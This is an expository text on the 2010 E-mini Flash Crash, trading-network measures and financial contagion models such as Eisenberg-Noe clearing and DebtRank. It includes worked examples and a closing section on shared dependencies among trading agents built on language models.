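Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini from 3 to 6 May by how much they traded and how much their holdings changed. They classed an account as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, usually ended the day with a net position of no more than 5% of its volume, and kept its holdings steady during the day.

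| Class | How they identified it |
|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 intermediaries with the most trades |
| Market makers | All other intermediaries |
| Fundamental buyers and sellers | Ended the day with a net purchase or sale of at least 15% of their own volume |
| Small traders | Traded fewer than ten contracts that day |
| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else, including many arbitrageurs |

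They classified intermediaries by their behaviour before the crash, so an account that traded differently on the day of the crash stayed in its class. The classes describe trading patterns. The records do not identify each account's software, although the 16 accounts that accounted for about a third of trading volume must have been using programs.

These accounts traded heavily but were willing to hold only small positions. Over the four days, the high-frequency traders' combined position never went above roughly 4,000 contracts, and the market makers' never went above 1,500. While the price was falling on 6 May, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. These intermediaries could take only a fraction of that difference. Opportunistic traders took most of it, probably because they could hedge by selling shares at the same time.

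The 16 accounts traded the most but were poorly able to absorb a large sale. A supervisor looking only at trading activity would have judged them the most important in the market and missed this weakness.

### Why volume looked like liquidity

Volume counts a contract every time it changes hands. Suppose the fund sells 100 contracts, which pass through five high-frequency traders, one after another, before a long-term investor buys them. The six trades add up to a volume of 600 contracts, but only 100 have moved from the fund to someone who wants to keep them.

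The extra volume mattered because the fund's program used volume to decide how fast to sell. If the fund had sold the 100 contracts directly to the investor, the 9% rule would have called for nine more in the next minute. With the five extra transfers, it would have called for 54. Kyle, who co-wrote the academic study, argues in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that hot-potato trading sped up the sale in this way and probably increased its effect on the price.

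If the program's own contracts were the only source of volume, each would have to change hands more than 11 times for the feedback to make the program sell faster every minute. Other people's trading also counted towards the volume used to calculate the 9%, so the real program could speed up even if its contracts changed hands far fewer times.

By the figures above, high-frequency traders traded about 1,900 contracts a second at the worst moment, nearly twice the number left on the entire buy side of the order book. FOW quotes the official report's warning that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity, especially when prices are volatile. In *What Happened on May 6th* (2010), a note issued four days after the crash, even CME Group, which runs the exchange, used trading volume as one indicator of liquidity when it compared the E-mini with a fund that tracks the same index.

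A better check divides the change in a group's holdings by the amount it traded. For the 14 seconds of hot-potato trading, this ratio is 200/27,000, or 0.7%. Market makers aim to keep the ratio low, so a low value alone isn't alarming. M's is 5% on its quiet day (30 shares kept out of 570 traded). A supervisor should worry when the ratio is very low while volume is soaring, the price is falling and the order book is emptying.

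An ordinary transaction network would show only part of this. Sixteen accounts can have at most 240 directed edges among them, and once two accounts have traded in both directions, another thousand contracts between them would not change an unweighted network. The analyst has to weight the edges by quantity and track each account's holdings.

### What caused the crash

Regulators attribute the Flash Crash to a large automated sale in a market where liquidity was already thin. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to both the sale and bad economic news from Europe.

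High-frequency traders have been the most controversial suspects. Kyle argues that their holdings were too small for them to have caused or prevented the crash. They bought in the first few minutes, which slowed the fall. Shortly before the trading halt, they sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, as the price dropped sharply again.

To find out whether these traders had changed their behaviour, Kirilenko and colleagues compared the change in the traders' holdings each second with price changes in that second and the previous 20. While the price was falling, the relationship was about the same as on the three days before the crash. But the market makers, who normally bought as the price fell, were slower to do so during the crash.

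This result doesn't show that the high-frequency traders were blameless, though it is sometimes read that way. Every agent in the five-agent market also followed its usual rule throughout the price fall. A rule that is harmless when the order book is full can be harmful when the book is nearly empty. Kirilenko and colleagues warn that their comparison can't separate cause from effect, because holdings and prices influence each other from one second to the next.

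Accounts of the sale itself also differ. Menkveld and Yueshen recount that the data vendor Nanex argued the fund's program never submitted orders for immediate execution, which would make it a more passive seller than the regulators' account suggests. When they examined the program's orders, they found that half were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. They also argued that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that trading had become unusually one-sided hours before the crash.

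In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with market manipulation, including on the day of the crash. They accused him of spoofing, or placing large orders intending to cancel them before they trade. A transaction network cannot show how much this contributed to the crash, because an order that never trades creates no edge. Kirilenko and colleagues also had no data on such orders.

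Some of these explanations are compatible, because a crash can require a nervous market, a trigger and a shortage of buyers all at once. The trading records give the strongest evidence for the shortage of buyers. They don't show whether adding a price limit to the program would have prevented the crash, though the lack of one seems the most obvious flaw in its design.

### Do network measures lead the market?

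It is easy to find a pattern in a single event like the crash after it has happened. *Trading Networks* (Adamic, Brunetti and colleagues, 2017) studies the same contract under ordinary conditions. It uses more than 7.2 million trades made by 31,585 accounts in August 2009 and builds a separate network from every 600 consecutive trades. This gives 12,032 networks, each covering about 41 seconds on average.

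Their main measure, centralization, shows whether one side of the market is dominated by a few traders. It uses the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i (2r_i - N - 1)\,k_i}{N E}$$

N is the number of traders, E is the number of edges, $k_i$ is trader i's degree, and $r_i$ is the trader's rank, from 1 for the fewest partners to N for the most. Adamic and colleagues calculated G for buyers, using in-degrees, and for sellers, using out-degrees. Centralization is the buyers' G minus the sellers' G. A value near 1 indicates a dominant buyer, and a value near −1 indicates a dominant seller.

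Centralization had a correlation of 0.675 with the price change over the same 600 trades. In one example, a single large seller traded with many small buyers. Centralization was −0.74, and the price fell 0.1% in ten seconds.

But the price can fall even when one buyer dominates. On the day the five-agent market crashed, A, B and C each sold to M. G was 0.75 for buyers and 0.25 for sellers, so centralization was 0.5, yet the price fell from 100 to 96. M was the dominant buyer because it was the only buyer left. To tell whether a dominant buyer sought out the trades or sellers came to it, an analyst needs to know whose order was already waiting in the book. The crash data that Kirilenko and colleagues used include this for each trade.

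Centralization was almost as closely correlated with the imbalance between buying and selling (0.669, counting trades), and clustering was lower when a few traders made most of the trades (−0.621). The correlations with volatility and trading costs, which matter more to a supervisor, were weaker. Networks dominated by one side tended to have more volatile prices, but the correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in volatility. Trading costs tended to be lower when clustering was higher (−0.25). Average clustering was only 0.05, about what random pairing of traders would produce. With 12,032 networks, even a correlation of 0.03 is statistically significant, so significance is little evidence that a measure would be useful to a supervisor.

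Adamic and colleagues also used an assortativity index that is easy to misread because it rises when large traders deal with many small ones, whereas the usual measure falls.

The study used Granger tests to see what came first. These tests check whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past provides, which is weaker than showing causation. Together, the network measures helped predict volume, the time between trades, trading costs and the imbalance between buying and selling, but none of these helped predict the network measures as a group. For returns and volatility, prediction worked in both directions. The tests used the previous 12 networks, or around eight minutes of trading.

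To check whether the patterns could arise without any strategy, they then simulated traders who placed random orders and had no memory. The correlation between centralization and returns in the simulation was 0.605, almost as high as in the real market. That relationship is therefore largely mechanical, because a big order uses up many small ones and moves the price. The leads in the Granger tests mostly disappeared in the simulation, which suggests that they reflect how real traders behave.

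In a second check, they kept the number of times each trader bought and sold but assigned trading partners at random. They report that almost all the correlations vanished. This is puzzling because centralization depends on how many partners each trader has, not on who those partners are, so its correlation with returns should have largely survived. They didn't publish the figures for this check.

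The leads are evidence that the pattern of trading contains information that volume lacks, but they are far from a warning system. Adamic and colleagues report similar results for May and August 2008 and for two other share-index futures, but they tested how well the measures fitted past data and did not forecast trades outside it. All of their data predate the Flash Crash. They interpret high clustering as a sign of plentiful liquidity, but hot-potato trading among 16 accounts would probably also produce it, just when liquidity was disappearing.

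*Trading networks and liquidity provision* (Cohen-Cole, Kirilenko and Patacchini, 2014) linked the pattern of trades in E-mini contracts to individual traders' profits, and proposed a simple measure of how much the network amplifies a shock and how widely the shock spreads. Adamic and colleagues report that network spillovers in the study explained as much as 90% of the variation in individual returns. That is an impressive fit, but it doesn't predict market trouble. None of these E-mini studies distinguishes fixed-rule programs from learning programs or from people.

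### Natural gas futures and the end of the trading pit

In the natural gas study, Betancourt and colleagues tried to predict the network itself. They objected that results depend too much on which summary measure an analyst picks, and their own data support this. They looked for sudden changes in the 201 weekly networks using two pairs of measures: average degree with clustering, and clustering with assortativity. Both pairs showed a change in September 2006, but they gave different results for whether and when anything else had changed.

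They therefore modelled every possible trade. Their model sorts the 71 traders into groups and estimates a probability that a member of one group will sell to a member of another:

$$P(i \text{ sells to } j) = \theta_{g(i),\,g(j)}$$

Here g(i) is trader i's group. If the probability for groups 1 and 2 is 0.6, each trader in group 1 has a 60% chance of selling to any given trader in group 2 that week. The market can also switch between several states, each with its own groups and probabilities.

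The model found four states. The first ended in early September 2006, when electronic trading began alongside the exchange's trading floor. Before then, traders were slightly more likely to deal with others like themselves, and their partners often traded with each other. Afterwards, the networks became less clustered and strongly disassortative, meaning that traders tended to deal with others unlike themselves. Betancourt and colleagues suggest that social ties mattered less once a computer matched orders, which fits the timing well.

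Another state began in August 2007, around the start of the financial crisis, and lasted 37 weeks. The timing at best suggests a link to the crisis. The model used all four years of data to place the boundaries between states, so the boundaries were set in hindsight. With several boundaries in four eventful years, one could also easily fall near important news by chance.

Betancourt and colleagues used only earlier data to forecast who would sell to whom in each of the last ten weeks. They scored the forecasts by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair that did trade above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. Their model averaged 87%, and a rival that made direct use of the previous week's network averaged 89%. They didn't report the score for simply assuming that last week's partners would trade again, so it is hard to know how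 much either model adds.

If a large trader were close to failing, a forecast of who would trade with it the next week could still be useful to a supervisor. But the forecast doesn't cover prices or the failure itself, and the traders studied were professionals dealing for their own accounts in the 2000s, many on a trading floor.

### Market maker or bottleneck

Centrality alone doesn't show whether a trader makes the market safer, and it may not even show whether that trader is winning or losing. *Network Topology of an Experimental Futures Exchange* (Wang, Tseng and colleagues, 2007) describes an early experiment in which 496 people traded for 30 days in an online market on the Taipei mayoral election. The biggest winners and the biggest losers both had many trading partners and high betweenness.

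In the E-mini, Adamic and colleagues found that a centrality score for the seven largest traders was higher in periods when prices fell. They interpret this as market making, since a market maker buys when others are selling. The relationship is weak, and the whole model explained only about 3% of the variation in returns.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, by contrast, tended to buy in the same seconds that the price rose. They normally accounted for 34% of the buying that used up waiting sell orders. Their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts before the price moved up and 15% for the first 100 at the new price. This fits a strategy of buying from slower traders before they update their offers. Such a trader can be central to the network without offering much protection when prices fall.

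Inventory is the first piece of extra information a supervisor needs. If H is a trader's current holding, L is the most it will hold and s is the rate at which it is taking on contracts that it can't pass on, it will stop buying after

$$t = \frac{L - H}{s}$$

On 6 May the fund sold 35,000 contracts in about 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. The intermediaries' combined holdings stayed below 6,000 contracts over the four days. If they had started with no contracts and had been the only buyers, they would have run out of room in just over two minutes. In the five-agent market, M could buy 300 shares because it started with none. If it had carried over the 30 shares from the quiet day, it would have run out of room during C's sale instead of after it. M's place in the network would be the same in both cases.

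A supervisor would usually have to estimate L from past behaviour. That would have worked reasonably well in 2010, because the high-frequency traders kept within similar limits before and during the crash. It is riskier for an agent that continues to learn after deployment, since its limit may change without anyone deciding to change it.

How quickly traders withdraw matters as much as the limit. Nobody in the E-mini market had a formal duty to keep offering prices, and some of the accounts that had acted as market makers earlier in the week didn't trade at all on 6 May. Transaction records show that a trader has withdrawn only after its trades have stopped. A supervisor who also had the order book could measure how many contracts each central trader was offering to buy, how quickly it cancelled those offers when the price dropped, and whether anyone else replaced them.

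## How losses and forced selling spread between agents

When buyers run out in a falling market, the seller and everyone else who owns the asset become poorer, and some of those other owners may have to sell too. This spread of losses or forced selling from one participant to others is called contagion.

*Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect contagion. Direct contagion spreads through contracts, as when a borrower fails to repay and the lender takes the loss. Indirect contagion spreads through overlapping portfolios, where different participants hold the same assets. A forced sale by one participant lowers the value of what the others own, even if they have no contract with the seller.

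Most research on how losses and forced selling spread concerns banks and funds. Autonomous trading agents on an exchange rarely lend to each other, so the debts that matter are mainly those between the firms that own the agents and the banks that finance those firms. Overlapping portfolios can connect two agents that have never traded with each other.

### Unpaid debts

When firms owe each other money, what each firm can pay depends on what the others pay it. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to solve for all the payments at once. The lecture notes *Clearing Payment Vector* set out the model's three rules. A firm never pays more than it has. Its owners receive nothing until it has paid its debts. If it can't pay everyone in full, it pays all its creditors the same fraction of what it owes them. These rules give the clearing equation:

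$$p_i = \min\left(\bar p_i,\; e_i + \sum_j \Pi_{ji}\,p_j\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is what firm i pays, $\bar p_i$ is what it owes, $e_i$ is its money from outside the group, and $\Pi_{ji}$ is the share of firm j's debts that j owes to i. Each firm pays the smaller of its full debt and everything it has.

For example, suppose X owes 60 to Y and 40 to Z, Y owes 50 to Z, and Z owes 30 to X. X has 40 from outside, and Y and Z have 10 each. If Z pays in full, X has 70 to cover debts of 100, so it pays 42 to Y and 28 to Z. Y then has 52, which covers the 50 it owes, and Z has 88, which covers the 30 it owes, so only X defaults.

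Now suppose X loses another 10. It can pay only 36 to Y and 24 to Z. Y then has 46 but owes 50, so it defaults too, even though its own outside money hasn't changed.

The owners' combined wealth falls from 60 to 50, which is the 10 that X lost. The clearing model moves a loss around without enlarging it, because whatever a debtor fails to pay is both the creditor's loss and the debtor's saving. For the total loss to exceed the initial one, the model must include something else, such as bankruptcy costs, falling loan values or forced sales.

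Eisenberg and Noe proved that a solution always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one. There can be more than one if, for example, two firms owe each other 10 and have no other money, since both could pay 10 or both could pay nothing. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), a later paper with the same main title as theirs, assumes that payments can't start without outside money and proves that every system then has exactly one solution.

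### Losses before default

A loan to a weakened borrower is worth less even before the borrower defaults. DebtRank, an algorithm that Battiston and collaborators introduced in 2012, includes these earlier losses. If a borrower loses 10% of its equity (its assets minus its debts), each lender reduces the value of its loan to that borrower by 10%. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, derived a revised version from banks' balance sheets:

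$$h_i(t+1)=\min\left[1,\;h_i(t)+\sum_j \Lambda_{ij}\bigl(h_j(t)-h_j(t-1)\bigr)\right]$$

The variable $h_i(t)$ is the fraction of its original equity that bank i has lost by round t, and $\Lambda_{ij}$ is i's loan to j divided by i's equity. If a lender with equity of 20 has lent 8 to a borrower, Λ is 0.4, so a 10% loss at the borrower costs the lender 4% of its equity. The lender's own lenders then reduce the value of their loans, and so on. In each round, banks pass on only their new losses. Once a bank has lost all its equity, it defaults and passes on no further losses.

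Bardoscia and colleagues applied this to 183 listed European banks from 2008 to 2013. They simulated a 0.5% fall in the value of every bank's outside assets, and contagion multiplied the loss by about three in normal periods and six during the crisis. The data contained only each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, so they generated 100 plausible networks in which 5% of the possible loans existed. The results therefore don't describe the actual network.

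The results also depend heavily on the write-down rule. Caccioli reports that models usually show little contagion in real interbank networks if they pass on losses only after a default. A lender may ignore a small loss at a healthy borrower, so later versions of DebtRank pass on small losses less than proportionally.

### The selling loop

With overlapping portfolios, contagion often starts with leverage. Suppose an agent has assets of 100 and equity of 25, so its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 4, the most its lender allows. A loss of 1 leaves it with assets of 99 and equity of 24. At a leverage of 4 it may now hold only 96, so it must sell 3. In general, an agent with leverage L that loses x must sell

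$$(L-1)\,x$$

to return to its limit. If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.1%, selling 3 lowers it by 0.3%. Another agent that holds 100 of the same asset then loses 0.3. If that agent is also at its limit, it has to sell too, and the loop continues.

A lender can make the loop worse by tightening the limit during a crisis. *An Agent-based Model of Contagion in Financial Networks* (Pinheiro and Coelho, 2017) simulates repurchase agreements, which are short loans in which the borrower sells an asset and promises to buy it back. The lender applies a haircut, lending less than the asset is worth. In the model, the haircut is 1 minus the probability of selling the asset in the current period. If that probability drops from 90% to 70%, the loan available against an asset worth 100 drops from 90 to 70. The borrower must then find 20 in cash, even if the asset's price hasn't changed.

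In decentralised finance, which runs on blockchain programs, forced selling is already automatic. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (Aufiero, Bartolucci and colleagues, 2025) describes how these programs sell a borrower's collateral as soon as its value falls below a set level. The programs are agents that follow fixed rules, so no one can choose to wait for a better price.

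Selling early to reduce risk can also destabilise the financial system. *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues, 2012) models banks that own some of the same assets. According to Caccioli's review, the system was less stable when banks sold to keep their leverage on target than when they waited until they were insolvent. The harder they tried to reach the target, the less stable the system became. A trading program that corrects its leverage every second would be an extreme case of this behaviour.

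### A test for amplification

The same calculation works for both debts and forced sales. Let A be a matrix in which the entry $a_{ij}$ is the loss to agent i for each unit that agent j loses. If s lists the agents' first losses, the next round adds As, the round after that adds A²s, and so on. Every loss is either part of the first shock or the result of another loss, so the total T satisfies

$$T=s+AT, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad T=(I-A)^{-1}s$$

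Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of losses it multiplies unchanged. The formula holds only if the losses in each round eventually shrink to nothing and add up to a finite total, which happens when the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which losses eventually grow or shrink from one round to the next. If it is 1 or more, a shock can keep the total growing without limit.

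Take three agents with the same coupling a between each pair and, for simplicity, no effect of an agent's sales on its own holdings:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&a&a\\a&0&a\\a&a&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If each agent first loses 1, each loses another 2a in the next round, because it has two neighbours, and (2a)² in the round after that. Each agent's total loss is therefore 1/(1 − 2a). The largest eigenvalue is 2a.

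In the selling loop, the coupling is the price fall per unit sold, times the amount sold per unit lost, times the other agent's holding. If each agent holds 100 and each unit sold lowers the price by 0.1%, the coupling is 0.1(L − 1). The results are:

| Leverage | Coupling | Largest eigenvalue | Total loss for a first loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 5.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 10 |
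| 6 | 0.50 | 1 | No finite total |

Raising leverage from 4 to 5.5 quadruples the damage, and raising it slightly further makes the damage unbounded. An agent's own sales also reduce the value of what it still holds. If this effect also had a coupling of 0.30, the total damage at a leverage of 4 would be 10 instead of 2.5. Caccioli cites work showing that a leveraged investor can bankrupt itself by trying to sell.

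The example also shows why Bardoscia and colleagues revised DebtRank. In the original version, each bank passes on losses only once. If one of the three agents loses 1 and the coupling is 0.30, the total loss across the group is 1.96 in the original version and 2.5 in the revised one. At a coupling of 0.45, the totals are 2.71 and 10, so the original version underestimates losses most when the system is close to instability. On the European data, the revised version gave losses 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as the original.

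Real losses can't be infinite, because an agent can't lose more than everything it has. Bardoscia and colleagues explain that an eigenvalue above 1 means at least one bank will default. Defaulted banks then drop out of the matrix, and the remaining system may be stable. With three agents and a coupling of 0.60, the eigenvalue is 1.2. After one agent defaults, the eigenvalue for the other two is 0.6. A default stabilizes the selling loop less, because the lender may still sell the failed agent's assets.

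Loops of exposure are especially dangerous. Suppose a loss at X causes a loss 0.8 times as large at Y, and Y's losses affect Z in the same way. A loss of 1 at X then leads to total losses of 2.44. If Z's losses also affect X in the same way, the total rises to 5. *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (2016) examines how such loops arise. According to Caccioli, the study started with sparse networks without loops and added links at random, while keeping each bank's total lending and borrowing the same. The networks tended to become less stable, even though each bank had spread its loans more widely.

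### Ranking agents, assets and links

An analyst can rank agents by the damage they can cause by shocking each one in turn and adding up the losses across the system. In the linear model, the total for agent j is the sum of column j of $(I-A)^{-1}$. An agent's average loss over all the shocks measures how vulnerable it is.

Suppose P, Q and R hold the same asset and, as before, each unit sold lowers the asset's price by 0.1%. P is by far the largest but has no debt.

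| Agent | Assets | Leverage | System loss if the agent loses 1 | System loss if its assets lose 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Q | 60 | 6 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| R | 60 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

P never has to sell, so its losses stay with P. A loss of 1 at Q forces Q to sell assets worth 5, which costs P 1.5 and R 0.3, and R then has to sell too. When each agent loses the same amount, Q therefore ranks first, although it is a fifth of P's size. If each agent's assets instead lose 1% of their value, P ranks first again because 1% of its assets is a much larger sum. A ranking therefore means little unless the analyst states the size of the shock.

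Real systems show a similar pattern. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) credits the original DebtRank paper with showing that relatively small banks can be among the most important, which is known as being "too central to fail". *Systemic stress test model for shared portfolio networks* examined the largest institutional holders of Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government debt during the 2010 to 2012 crisis. The biggest holders usually mattered most, but smaller ones also became important when the system was unstable. The simulation closely matched the timeline of the crisis, but it was not a forecast because the model's parameters came from data on the same crisis.

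Bardoscia and colleagues found that the most vulnerable European banks were also the ones whose troubles could spread furthest and do the most damage.

An analyst can rank assets by the total loss that results from lowering each one's price, and rank links by how much deleting each one changes the total loss. Poledna and Thurner used a related calculation in a simulated banking system to tax each new loan between banks according to how much it added to systemic risk, as measured by DebtRank. According to Caccioli, the tax made large cascades less likely without reducing lending to the economy, whereas a tax based only on loan size did reduce it.

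In the linear model, the effects of separate shocks add up, so testing agents one at a time is enough. This is not enough if agents react only when they reach a limit, because two losses that are harmless separately can together push a third agent past its limit.

### A simulated flash crash across 50 assets

Most models of overlapping portfolios use a formula for price impact. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) instead gave each asset an order book, so that prices came from simulated orders. In its main experiments, 50 funds owned 50 assets and borrowed from one bank. Traders in each order book followed simple rules based on how different types of account behaved in the E-mini market around the May 2010 crash. All of these agents followed fixed rules, and most had almost no strategy.

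Each fund did nothing until its leverage rose more than a set tolerance above its starting level. The bank then issued a margin call, a demand that the fund reduce its leverage at once, and the fund began selling all its assets. It placed an order about every ten seconds and limited each one to 9% of the previous minute's volume, the same limit used by the May 2010 selling program. If the fund lost all its capital, the bank took over and continued selling.

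Each run covered about 83 minutes in steps of 50 milliseconds. A fifth of the way through, Paulin and colleagues added a seller large enough to cause a flash crash in one randomly chosen asset. They defined a flash crash as a fall of 5% within five minutes, and a default cascade as more than 5% of the funds defaulting.

They varied leverage from 1 to 20, the funds' starting capital from $0.1 million to $5 million, and the tolerance from 0.2% to 10%. They measured leverage as loans divided by capital, so a leverage of 3 in their tests equals 4 in the examples above. The system shifted abruptly from almost no defaults to almost certain collapse as leverage or capital rose, or as the tolerance fell. In tests that varied one factor at a time, every cascade bankrupted all 50 funds. Funds with more capital were more dangerous because they had more to sell.

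The tolerance had a particularly large effect. At a leverage of 3 and a tolerance of 1%, a fund gets a margin call when its portfolio falls by 0.25%, though it would take a fall of 25% to bankrupt it. At a tolerance of 3%, the margin call comes after a fall of 0.73%, and at tolerances above 3%, flash crashes hardly spread from one asset to another. Paulin and colleagues had no data on the tolerances that real lenders use, so it is unclear whether those are above or below 3%.

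A separate test with one asset examined the size and timing of the program's sell orders. For any given time between orders, crashes almost never happened below a certain order size. Paulin and colleagues point out that two traders using the same order size and timing are equivalent to one trader placing orders twice as often. An order limit that is safe for one agent may therefore be unsafe when many agents use it.

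They then varied how many assets each fund held, which they called diversification, and how strongly funds preferred assets that others already held, which they called crowding. They ran 10,500 simulations at three levels of leverage:

- At a leverage of 3, default cascades were likely unless funds held very few assets.
- At a leverage of 2, cascades became more likely as diversification rose to 5–10% of the assets, and less likely beyond that.
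- At a leverage of 1.5, diversification helped sooner, and there were no cascades when funds held at least 75% of the assets.

Crowding made the system less stable at the two lower levels of leverage, as expected. At a leverage of 3, it usually made cascades less likely, which surprised Paulin and colleagues. They traced this to funds putting different amounts into different assets. In a crowded market, the large investments are concentrated in the same few assets, so a random shock often hits one in which the funds have little money. The benefit disappeared when the funds divided their money equally. Crowding therefore helped partly because the first shock was less likely to hit a heavily held asset, and that protection would not apply if a real crash started in one. Even shocks to little-held assets often caused cascades.

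Because distress spread within minutes, Paulin and colleagues concluded that precautions might work better than intervention during a crash. Their speed figures are inconsistent. They report a maximum of about 200 flash crashes a minute, which they say means that 80% of the crashes occurred within five minutes of the first. By their own formula, with 50 assets, a rate of 200 a minute would give about 12 seconds, while five minutes would give a rate of about eight a minute. Either figure would leave a supervisor very little time to act.

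The simulation reproduced several features of real prices, including frequent extreme movements, but not the long period of volatility after the 2010 crash. To save computing time, Paulin and colleagues divided the trader populations by 32. The original population included 16 high-frequency traders, so this leaves no more than one for each asset. They report similar results with populations eight times larger.

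### When connections absorb shocks and when they spread them

More connections let agents share a loss, but they also give it more paths to follow. Gai and Kapadia's 2010 model, which Caccioli describes, shows how these effects compete. Every bank has equity E and lends a total of W, divided equally among k borrowers. When a borrower fails, the lender loses the whole loan. If m of its borrowers fail, the lender fails too when

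$$\frac{m}{k}>\frac{E}{W}$$

A bank with equity of 4 that lends 20 equally among four borrowers has lent 5 to each, so the failure of one borrower bankrupts it. Gai and Kapadia call such a bank vulnerable. If the bank instead lends the 20 equally among ten borrowers, it has lent 2 to each and survives until a third borrower fails.

Gai and Kapadia connected the banks at random. When banks had fewer than one link on average, the network was split into small groups, so a failure couldn't travel far. With somewhat more links, many vulnerable banks were connected to each other, and one failure could bring down a large part of the system. Gai and Kapadia describe a system with many more links as "robust yet fragile", because few banks were vulnerable and cascades were rare, but a cascade that did start could reach almost every bank.

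The sellers in the five-agent market are similarly vulnerable, because a single sale is enough to push the next agent to its limit.

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) found that dense connections make a financial system more stable when shocks are small and less stable when they are large. Suppose a firm can borrow from one creditor or equally from four, and each creditor has equity of 4. If the firm fails to repay 12, a single creditor would fail, but four creditors would lose 3 each and survive. If it fails to repay 20, a single creditor would fail, but four creditors would lose 5 each and all fail.

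These results are compatible. Gai and Kapadia varied the number of connections, while Acemoglu and colleagues also considered how much loss the connections had to carry. Both found that diversification does not always make a system safer. *Contagion in financial systems* (2017) notes that Gai and Kapadia's rule that creditors lose everything is severe, so their model probably overstates how easily defaults spread when creditors recover part of their money.

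The remedy can't be left entirely to the participants. In a working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues show that banks may build an inefficient network because they consider the effects on their immediate creditors but not on the rest of the system. The Bank of England's committee had the same concern about firms that deploy AI agents.

The arrangement of the links matters as well as their number. Caccioli cites simulations in which networks with a few heavily connected banks were more resilient to random failures but less resilient to the failure of one of those banks. Networks in which well-connected banks mostly dealt with poorly connected ones were more stable. The Shenzhen and natural gas trading networks also have that pattern, but their edges are trades rather than debts, so the pattern doesn't show that those markets are safe.

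Caccioli describes a study of Austrian banks that tested contagion through loan defaults, through overlapping portfolios, and through both at once. When the banks' outside assets were similar enough, the two routes together could destabilise the system even though neither caused large cascades by itself. A supervisor who models loans and asset holdings separately could therefore miss this risk.

### Which assumptions fail first

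Many of these models assume that price impact is linear, meaning that selling twice as much lowers the price (or its logarithm) twice as far. Paulin and colleagues surveyed 12 models of shared assets, all of which made this assumption. The assumption is most misleading in a crisis, when the order book is emptying. In the three-agent example with a leverage of 4, increasing price impact by two thirds raises the coupling from 0.30 to 0.50, and the losses no longer converge. An eigenvalue calculated on the morning of the May 2010 crash could have indicated that losses would converge and been badly wrong by the afternoon.

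The models also need data on holdings. Paulin and colleagues suggest using US funds' public filings but note that lending terms are highly confidential. They assume that large funds keep the same positions until a crash begins. This is reasonable for a fund that takes days to build a position, but not for a program that may replace its entire portfolio within minutes.

For an agent that keeps learning, the first assumption to fail is probably that its behaviour is fixed. Each column of A describes how one agent's losses affect the others, which depends on how that agent responds. A learning agent may start selling before it reaches its limit, or choose different assets to sell, even if its holdings and lender stay the same. Paulin and colleagues cite research showing that the choice of assets can greatly change systemic risk, but the funds in their own model always sell assets in proportion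 to their holdings.

Some behaviour will remain predictable. A lender can force a learning agent to sell just as it can a fixed-rule program, and blockchain liquidations follow the same code whoever the borrower is. But a leverage limit only sets the minimum sale. At a leverage of 4, an agent that loses 1 must sell at least 3. If three such agents each learned to sell 5 instead, the coupling would rise from 0.30 to 0.50 and the system would be unstable. A supervisor with perfect data on their holdings and limits, assuming minimum sales, would still calculate a multiplier of 2.5.

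Simulations could replace the fixed rules with learned ones. In Pinheiro and Coelho's model, some stock traders already learn their forecasting rules, but leverage limits and haircuts still follow fixed formulas. In *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo*, Ishbulatov (2026) proposes training neural networks on real traders' behaviour and running large groups of them in a simulated order book. He hasn't built the system, so there are no results yet. He also proposes comparing the networks with traders that have almost no strategy, to test whether the learned behaviour makes the simulation more realistic.

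## Links created by shared models, data and messages

A forced-selling loop needs a chain in which one agent's sale costs another agent money. Agents can also sell together without such a chain, even if they have never traded with each other, because they read the same news, ask the same model to interpret it or follow the same risk rule. This shared dependence, called monoculture, creates links that a transaction network doesn't contain.

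### A network with two layers

An analyst can draw these links by putting the agents in one layer and the things they depend on in another. Suppose the four sellers in the five-agent market now run on language models, with these suppliers and rules:

| Agent | Model | News feed | Risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model 1 | Feed 1 | Volatility limit |
| B | Model 1 | Feed 2 | Volatility limit |
| C | Model 2 | Feed 1 | Volatility limit |
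| D | Model 2 | Feed 2 | Stop-loss |

An edge joins each agent to each item it depends on. To project this network onto the agents, the analyst counts the items that each pair has in common:

$$w_{ij}=\sum_k b_{ik}\,b_{jk}$$

Here $b_{ik}$ is 1 if agent i depends on item k and 0 otherwise. Ito and colleagues counted shared securities in the same way. A shares two items with B and two with C, but none with D. The other three pairs share one item each. C and D didn't trade with each other on the quiet day, but a fault in model 2 would affect both.

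The projection helps find groups of agents that are likely to act together, but it doesn't show why. It also grows quickly, since one provider with 1,000 customers creates 499,500 edges between them. The original two layers are better for predicting what would happen if a supplier failed. The volatility limit has three edges, more than any other item, so a flaw in it would affect the most agents. If the analyst weights each edge by the money the agent manages, the total shows how much of the market the flaw would reach.

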